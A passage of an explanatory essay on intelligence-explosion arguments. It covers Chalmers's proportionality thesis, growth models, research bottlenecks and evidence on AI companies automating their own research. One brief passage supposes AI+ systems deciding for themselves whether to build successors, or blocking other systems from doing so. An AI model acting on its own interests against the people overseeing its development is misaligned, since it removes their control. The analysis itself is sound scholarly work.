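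Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who wrote one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that the premise requires only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, quotes another objection, from the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Walsh thinks the argument confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. A program that plays superb chess, for instance, may be unable to design a better chess program. Walsh cites Chalmers's remark about improving the learning algorithm as an example of the mistake, but in that remark people improve the algorithm, not the AI. The objection is much stronger against the amplification premise, in which the machines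 are the designers.

Chalmers also considered enhanced brains. He took present-day humans as the baseline and counted people with implants as partly artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be an AI+. Such a person might find further enhancements that nobody else could, and start an intelligence explosion. But he expected neurons to limit the speed of any mind that kept a biological core, and thought the brain's architecture might limit its thinking too. He therefore considered such enhancement "at best a first stage", after which people would either replace the biological core or design new minds from scratch.

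Iterated embryo selection would make reproduction an extendible method, but only until the embryos carried all the favourable variants found among the donors. Further rounds would then add nothing, however intelligent the geneticists were.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argued for the amplification premise by mathematical induction, a form of proof in which each case guarantees the next. AI₁ is the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, the series will eventually reach AI++.

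Most of the argument that smarter designers make still smarter ones is true by definition. The claim that needs evidence is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can design something significantly more intelligent than anything the creator could have designed. This follows from Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His argument needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system over, say, a hundred generations.

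The result depends heavily on whether the gains shrink. The table shows three cases that start from an ability of 1 and have the same first gain of 10%, but differ after that.

| Gain in each generation | After 2 generations | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.21 | 2.59 | 13,781 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

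With a steady gain of 10% per generation, the hundredth generation is about 13,800 times as able as the start. If each gain is half the one before, which is Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, ability levels off about 21% above the start, a level the steady series reaches in two generations. In the middle row, ability keeps rising forever but takes more than 600 generations to double. All three rows begin with the same 10% gain, so an observer could not tell them apart from the first gain alone.

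McDermott tried to refute the induction by pointing out that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers correctly answered that his definitions rule this out, because every step in his series has to be at least δ. But McDermott can still object that at some point nobody will be able to build the next system, which the definitions do not rule out.

The numbers in the table also depend on the scale. Suppose a measure of ability starts at 100 and rises by 10% a generation. Someone else could measure the same machines by the base-10 logarithm of that score, which starts at 2 and rises by about 0.04 a generation, so the percentage gains shrink steadily. After a hundred generations, the original score has grown about 13,800-fold, while its logarithm has only tripled, to about 6.1. Chalmers accepted that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is another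 on which it fails. He replied that only measures that roughly match people's intuitive idea of intelligence are relevant, and suggested that AI++ should require a fixed multiple of human intelligence, perhaps a hundred times.

This reply is fair, but it leaves the multiple without much meaning. IQ does not help, because it only ranks people. However, the choice of scale does not affect whether the hundredth machine can do things that no human could ever learn to do. The proportionality thesis would be clearer as a claim about what each generation can build, but it would then be harder to do arithmetic with.

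### Doing without intelligence

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone could compare it across humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument using two capacities, G and H. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, that rises when G rises enough. Programming ability might be G, since better programmers may be able to write programs that program better still.

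To make this precise, let G(*x*) be how much of the capacity system *x* has, and G′(*x*) the most that any system *x* could create would have. The argument makes two assumptions about G:

- G′(humans) > G(humans), so people can create something that exceeds them.
- If one later system has *k* times as much G as another, its G′ is at least *k* times as large.

Suppose people create a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is now a ratio. By the second assumption, the highest G that machine can create is at least δ times the highest G people can create, so its successor can have at least δ² times human G. The *n*th machine can have at least δⁿ times human G. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. H may rise more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations.

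A system well below human level in most respects could begin the series if it were good enough at improving itself.

An explosion in programming ability might not increase wisdom or skill at making peace. Chalmers thought a trait might increase even if better designers don't have more of it themselves. For example, better designers are not obviously happier, but they may be better at designing happy systems, so happiness could rise if they chose to use that skill.

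### Would cleverer people make people cleverer?

For human enhancement, G would have to be the ability to find ways of raising human ability, which mostly means skill in neuroscience or genetics. If geneticists raised people's IQs, the loop would continue only if a higher IQ made the next generation better at this research and better researchers found larger enhancements.

Intelligence probably makes some difference to research, but the link is loose. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that many contemporaries of Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Choosing embryos for IQ would not necessarily select for whatever made Turing better at this.

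The research may also be limited more by data and time than by the researchers' intelligence. Smarter geneticists might work out sooner how to make human eggs from stem cells, and might get more out of the same data. They would still need DNA and test results from very large numbers of people, and would still have to wait about twenty years to see how the children turned out. Doubling a geneticist's speed shortens a project only slightly if most of the project is waiting.

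Drug research is a rough example of how progress can slow even as people score higher on intelligence tests. Thorstad cites figures showing that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Over those fifty years, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, for a total of about 15 points, or one standard deviation. This isn't a fair test of enhancement, because much of the Flynn effect may have nothing to do with research ability, and the decline might have been worse without it. Thorstad argues that productivity fell because earlier researchers had already found the easy drugs. If the easy ways of improving a brain run out as quickly, a gain of 15 points per generation would not be enough to keep the loop going.

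The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because the Flynn effect and cultural progress would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 IQ points, which would make people far more intelligent than anyone today, but the gap would still be smaller than the one between a human and a mouse.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument that applies even more directly to people. In the parody, a superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers pointed out that nobody knows how to train the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils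 who are 10% better at teaching, and that pupils' brains would limit what teachers could achieve. He thought a defender of the intelligence explosion could argue that these objections don't apply to designing AI. They do apply to drugs and tutoring, which work on the same kind of brain in every generation. Genetic changes and implants are an intermediate case, because they alter the brain but do not remove its limits.

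### What could stop the series

Chalmers divided the ways his argument could fail into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would prevent any important capacity from amplifying itself. Greater-than-human intelligence might be impossible, which he thought unlikely. It might be possible but beyond humans' ability to create, in which case the series would never start. Or the returns might diminish, as in the bottom row of the table, which he considered the most serious structural obstacle.

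A related worry is that designers who improve a mind in small steps could get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even though much better designs exist. Evolution often gets stuck like this. Chalmers replied that minds can vary in so many ways that some small change is usually an improvement, and that designers can also skip the small steps and directly build a very different design that looks promising. Engineers do this when they abandon one kind of engine for another. But designers would need some idea of which very different minds would work better, and nobody yet has a theory of intelligence that would provide it.

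Correlation obstacles are cases in which G increases explosively but no other important capacity increases with it. Chalmers thought enough capacities would probably rise together to make the explosion matter, though he called this a substantive open question.

Chalmers worried most about manifestation obstacles, or defeaters. A war or an accident could end the research, or the machines could run short of energy or money. Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of some resource. He expected the energy supply to last for many generations of AI+, and these systems might also find new sources.

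Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the American military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not stop the research, because another country would then be more likely to build AI+ first. The machines might also choose not to build successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they saw that it was not in their interests. Chalmers took this possibility more seriously than Good, who had dismissed a science fiction version of it. If the first AI+ greatly valued creating better AI, Chalmers wrote, an explosion might be inevitable, but if other AI+ systems came first, they might be able to block it.

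The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive absent defeaters, so it can be true even if superintelligence never arrives. The argument is about what is possible for designers, so this is not a fault in it, but people often quote the conclusion without the condition.

### The Turing example

Chalmers offered little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He expected a 10% gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs and so, if anything, to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. His one example compared Turing with an average human. He argued that the difference in their design ability is relatively small but seems to have led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed "nothing of importance".

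Thorstad objects that the example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries were left and nothing had yet run short. Sceptics can agree that returns were high in the 1940s. They doubt that returns will stay high through a long series of improvements, and one early observation can't show that they will.

Thorstad's other objection is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Turing was exceptional at designing computers, and people who were more intelligent did not design them. So the example does not show that more intelligence produces proportionately more design ability. Chalmers could drop intelligence and talk only about design ability, as the version with G and H allows. Thorstad thinks this fails too, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference in design ability between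 Turing and an average person was small. The best evidence that the difference was large is that Turing designed a computer and the average person did not.

Both objections seem right, and together they mean this example gives the thesis almost no support. They do not show that the thesis is false, because one early gain, as the table illustrates, is consistent with either an explosion or almost no further progress. Settling the matter would require measurements from many successive generations in which each system actually helped design the next.

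In his 2012 reply, Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, and conceded that his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had come close to addressing the thesis. According to Awret's *Introduction* to the collection of commentaries (2012), Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, and that designing a machine that designs as well as humans do is much harder than Chalmers imagined.

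Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, answer recent critics, including Thorstad, without relying on Turing. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This partly concedes Thorstad's point, because the weak version claims less growth than the version he attacked. But they also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth accelerates, which are better support than a single anecdote. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet give a definitive answer about whether abilities will grow in proportion to the resources behind them.

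### Faster minds and more minds

Speed could also cause an explosion, and the argument for it does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion and credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who published it in 1985. Suppose human designers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once machines as capable as those designers take over, each doubling also makes the designers faster. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, then three, and

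2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

so computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Nobody expects this literally, since finite energy and the laws of physics would stop it. Chalmers's point is that the process might go on until it met those limits, which are probably far beyond the speed of a human brain.

The designers in this story become faster but never more intelligent. Each generation could instead be more intelligent than the last without being faster, so either explosion could happen alone. But they would reinforce each other. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, then after ten generations and just under four years the machines are about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. Two years of thinking then takes them about seventeen hours, and the other ninety generations follow almost at once.

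All of this assumes that designing a better machine requires only thinking. If each generation also needs a month to manufacture new chips, and no amount of thinking can shorten that month, a hundred generations take a little over twelve years, less than four of which are spent thinking.

Speed might be nearly as useful as intelligence. Chalmers asked his critics to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and said that it would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed dogs. Vinge doubted that even a very fast dog would ever have a human insight. Both can be right, because speed mainly helps a mind that could eventually solve the problem anyway, as the geniuses did. Chalmers agreed with another commentator, Marcus Hutter, that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, and suggested distinguishing faster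 hardware from better algorithms instead.

Solomonoff also considered what Chalmers calls a population explosion, in which the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly. People disagree about whether a thousand copies of one researcher are worth a thousand different researchers. When Kirk-Giannini posted a summary of the reply to Thorstad online, one reader objected that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and experience, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of an imaginary engineer, Ava, could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers do now, while a company that kept hiring different people would soon run out of good ones. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be worth about the same number of different engineers, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have her blind spots and lack the collaboration and fierce disagreement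 that usually drive science.

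## When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Step 5 of the argument is that the loop runs far and fast enough to matter. Each improvement makes the designers better at finding the next one, but designers also tend to make the easy improvements first. Fairly simple mathematics shows which effect is stronger.

### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of progress as a ratio:

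rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Thorstad examines in detail the two assumptions of Bostrom's model. The first is that the system contributes design effort in proportion to its intelligence. The second is that its recalcitrance falls as its intelligence rises, so a system that is twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit.

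Either assumption alone gives exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Together they give hyperbolic growth, in which the doublings get shorter and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose that intelligence *I* starts at 1, that human designers alone would double it every 18 months, and that the system begins by contributing as much effort as they do. Then

dI/dt = c × I × (1 + I)

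where *c* is 0.0385 per month. In the brackets, 1 is the human effort and *I* is the machine's. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18, which are the figures Thorstad quotes from Bostrom.

Bostrom based the assumption about recalcitrance on the history of computing. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If constant effort produces exponential growth, each unit of progress must be getting easier. But Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, and that a computer with twice the capacity is not twice as intelligent.

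Bostrom also described ways progress might suddenly become easy. Engineers who had emulated one brain could simplify the model to run faster. An AI could learn from a much larger library or run on more hardware. Or researchers might be a single insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but sees no reason to think they would produce a long explosion, since each could soon run out. He thinks the appeal to a single insight merely restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

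### The economists' equation

Economists have a similar model in which difficulty can rise as well as fall. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in general. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

where *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 68% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

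With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as someone trains and pays them. If *L* grows exponentially, *A* eventually does too, at λ/β times the rate. This ratio, called *r* or the returns to research effort, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives

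growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

again leaving out a constant. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and growth speeds up as *A* rises. If λ is smaller, *r* is below 1 and growth slows down.

Take λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that *r* is 1.5. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 1.19, and the next doubling takes 0.84 times as long. Adding up all the doublings gives

1 + 0.84 + 0.84² + 0.84³ + … ≈ 6.3

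so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about 6.3 years. With the two values swapped, *r* is 0.67 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The table shows the total time in years for three values of *r*.

| Growth in A | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (1 doubling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.6 | 5 | 7.3 |
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 5.2 | 10 | 24.6 |
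| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 6.1 | 20 | 164 |

The cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes about ten months when *r* is 1.5 and fourteen months when it is 0.67, and noisy data could easily hide that difference.

The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but all the doublings together take about fifteen times as long as the first. Bostrom's model, at the other extreme, effectively sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so *r* is infinite and a given percentage gain never gets harder to find. Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, rests on the same assumption.

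This version of the argument is about the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. If copies of the same AI share its blind spots and keep trying the same ideas, λ is low, which lowers *r*.

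### Why a runaway would end early

No real process does infinitely many things in 6.3 years, so some limit would stop the growth first, by capping either *A* or the speed of the feedback loop.

Software cannot become more efficient than the best possible algorithm for its hardware, and AI may run short of data about some subjects before it reaches that point. How much *r* matters depends on where such a ceiling lies. If *A* can rise only a hundredfold and the first doubling takes a year, the case with *r* = 1.5 reaches the ceiling in 4.3 years and the case with *r* = 0.67 in 11.4, provided both follow their curves until then. Even the slower case would be a very fast change by historical standards. If the ceiling is a million times above the start, the first case takes six years and the second more than 150.

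The second limit is the time each turn of the loop takes. Researchers, human or artificial, have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a finite number of finite improvements can never add up to infinity. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the turns keep getting shorter, with no minimum. Suppose each turn doubles *A*, the first takes a year, and none can take less than three months. With *r* = 1.5, the ninth doubling takes exactly three months. By then about five years have passed and *A* has grown 512-fold. After that it grows at a constant rate, sixteenfold a year, until it nears some ceiling.

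Yudkowsky uses an example from physics to show how much the length of a feedback cycle matters. In the first nuclear reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had given the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

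Each round of embryo selection takes about twenty years, so a thousandfold increase in research speed would take two centuries even if every generation doubled it. Unlike more efficient software, better enhancement also doesn't multiply the number of researchers, so *L* could grow only through each person's ability.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that growth in machine intelligence would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI took over the work, settle at a much faster constant rate, and finally level off. Because the acceleration would be temporary, we could not tell from a few years of fast growth how far it would go.

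### Are ideas too hard to find?

Thorstad has five objections to the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. One is that a long period of accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so believing in one requires extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough. Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down, as the world's population did after forecasters had projected that it would reach infinity in 2026.

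That is a fair demand of someone who predicts machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. It applies less to the claim that *r* is above 1, because *r* is an ordinary economic quantity that varies a lot between fields. A tenfold acceleration that soon levels off also needs much less evidence than one that continues through many orders of magnitude.

Another of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. His examples include drug research and agriculture. Rich countries increased their agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, after inflation, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

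Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips, which he takes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies kept increasing their research. By 2014, each unit of research effort achieved an eighteenth as much as it had in 1971. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problem is difficult regardless of who works on it.

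None of this requires *r* to be below 1. β represents falling research productivity, so the equation already accounts for it, even when *r* = 1.5. The outcome depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how fast technology grows. Erdil and colleagues describe a rough way to estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of the output by that of the input. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, or a little over four doublings. That gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

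So even in Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find, feedback would have easily outrun the difficulty if chips had done the research. They didn't, and the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies hired them, so there was no explosion. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find that returns have diminished much less in computer hardware than in other sectors. In their model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

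The figure of 5 is for transistors, however, and returns in other fields look much lower. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a 2020 estimate of about 0.32 for technology across the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues also warn that such estimates can be wrong if they leave out an important input. For instance, if faster computers caused some of the progress in software, attributing all of it to researchers makes *r* look too high. Thorstad is right that nobody can assume constant returns, but the history of research does not show that returns are too low either.

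### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, a ten-month research project might consist of nine months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months. If AI does them a hundred times faster, it takes 1.09 months, and no further speedup can bring it below one month.

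*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that even a tenfold gain would fit a decade of progress into each year. The slow tenth of the work may also shrink, because researchers would have a strong reason to redesign their experiments. Yudkowsky makes this point by contrasting an intelligent agent, which looks for a way around whatever is slowing it down, with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium bricks that couldn't push a control rod back out.

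For AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the computing power that experiments need. How serious it is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If computing becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a laboratory minimising its costs will raise its ratio of labour to computing by a percentage equal to the elasticity. A limited supply of computing caps the pace of research, however much labour is added, only if the elasticity is below 1.

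The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour becomes abundant and computing stays fixed. Labour initially has a weight of nine-tenths, as in the example of the ten-month project.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 times the effort | 10 times |
| 1 | 63 times | about 4,000 times |
| 2 | 83 times | about 8,100 times |

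An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as the nine-tenths rule. Someone who thinks clever researchers can nearly always find a way to learn more from fewer experiments is assuming a higher elasticity.

AI laboratories probably depend on labour much less than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's weight is a third and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research effort by only half. Even with an elasticity of 1, research effort rises much more slowly than the number of AI researchers. Growth with fixed computing would then accelerate only if *r* were above 3, instead of above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a value of roughly 1.25 for software.

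Nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive. The best test would be to assign research teams random amounts of each, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But their answers would only cover small changes, whereas an explosion might multiply the labour by thousands.

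The assumed elasticity can determine a model's result. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would need to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector to make economic growth explosive. They assume an elasticity of 1, which they acknowledge rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough to compensate.

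The amount of computing power can also grow. If AI makes money, its owners can buy more chips, which strengthens the loop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers an economy that reinvests its output in machines and AI workers as well as in research. If doubling all the machines and workers multiplies output by 2^*d*, growth is explosive when *r* + *d* is above 1. With the low estimate of 0.32 for *r*, any *d* above 0.68 is enough. This loop would be slower than one that only rewrites software.

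### Running out of room

Hardware will also run into physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He says most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has.

The end of Moore's law would not stop computing power from growing, because companies can build more chips as well as better ones. According to Davidson and colleagues, total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. This growth is expensive and can't outpace the rest of the economy forever. Software has limits too, but nobody knows where they are. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a component running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency, while some algorithms have improved by several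 orders of magnitude.

Physical limits on hardware could still stop a loop that improves only software. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If better algorithms need bigger computers, a software loop on fixed hardware would stall once the hardware was too small to benefit from new ones. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit big computers only because computers were getting bigger and they had little reason to look for other kinds. In that case, AI researchers with fixed hardware could look for algorithms that suit it.

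Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe.

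Part of this comes from the choice of scale, as with Chalmers's percentage gains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against the same opponent. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, so the chess and Go results do not show that progress is slow. This argument doesn't apply to weather forecasts, which have no such rating.

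A better reply is that the loop doesn't need intelligence to rise in proportion to computing. If more efficient software only let one AI think for longer, the gains might be too small to sustain the loop. Yudkowsky describes this as a world in which a million von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one. But more efficient software also makes it possible to run more AI researchers, and the equation already accounts for them getting in each other's way. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast.

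This reply defends the feedback loop by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence, so an explosion in *A* might not produce the superintelligence Good had in mind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones the wider economy needs. AI might become far better at writing efficient code, where a computer can check the results in minutes, without improving nearly as much at work that is hard to check. The loop could then run very fast inside an AI company while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly.

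## What automated AI research shows so far

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says some observers think this looks like the start of the loop Good described, while others see an ordinary improvement in tools, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. The share of the work AI does isn't enough to tell which view is right, because a good tool could do most of the work without making each new generation of AI better at improving the next.

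### What the companies count

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI's share of the code approved for the company's software rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This figure doesn't measure how useful the code was or whether anyone would otherwise have written it by hand. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. People also have to review what the AI writes, and this has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

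Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the same errors in judging research quality could affect both the research and its rating. Claude's quarter of the work may also account for much less than a quarter of the progress if people still make the most important decisions.

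OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, says that OpenAI's systems routinely complete such tasks. But Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

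All three claims are self-reported. The companies choose what to count, do the counting and decide when to publish. Their evidence can also be weaker than the headline suggests. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. Claude was by then scoring near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had therefore based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

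### How much faster research has become

In another survey, published with the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study in which AI tools made software engineers less productive. Those tools are now several generations old, so the trend is probably upward, but nobody has measured the current gain well.

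Anthropic did not conclude that AI had doubled its overall rate of progress. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If that is right, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress, so either the survey answers are too high or progress has sped up more than Anthropic believes.

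### Engineering and judgement

It is much easier for a computer to check whether a program runs than whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. Models that train on their own output improve at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and do worse at subjects where it can't.

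Open-ended research has no automatic checker, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had human experts grade the work of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools). The agents worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the graders were researchers who had written those papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model is used to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full access to the web. Neither agent could look up the answer, because it had not been published.

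The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

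Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders had already answered the questions their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Both companies have since released stronger models. The engineering was better than expected. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies comes from open-ended research. If most of it comes from tuning systems against clear targets, the rejections matter less, because agents with poor judgement could still make substantial progress in improving AI systems.

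### Where the estimates of r come from

Chan and colleagues make the most prominent case that automation could cause an intelligence explosion. Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that an explosion is plausible enough for governments to prepare for one, but they do not claim that it has begun.

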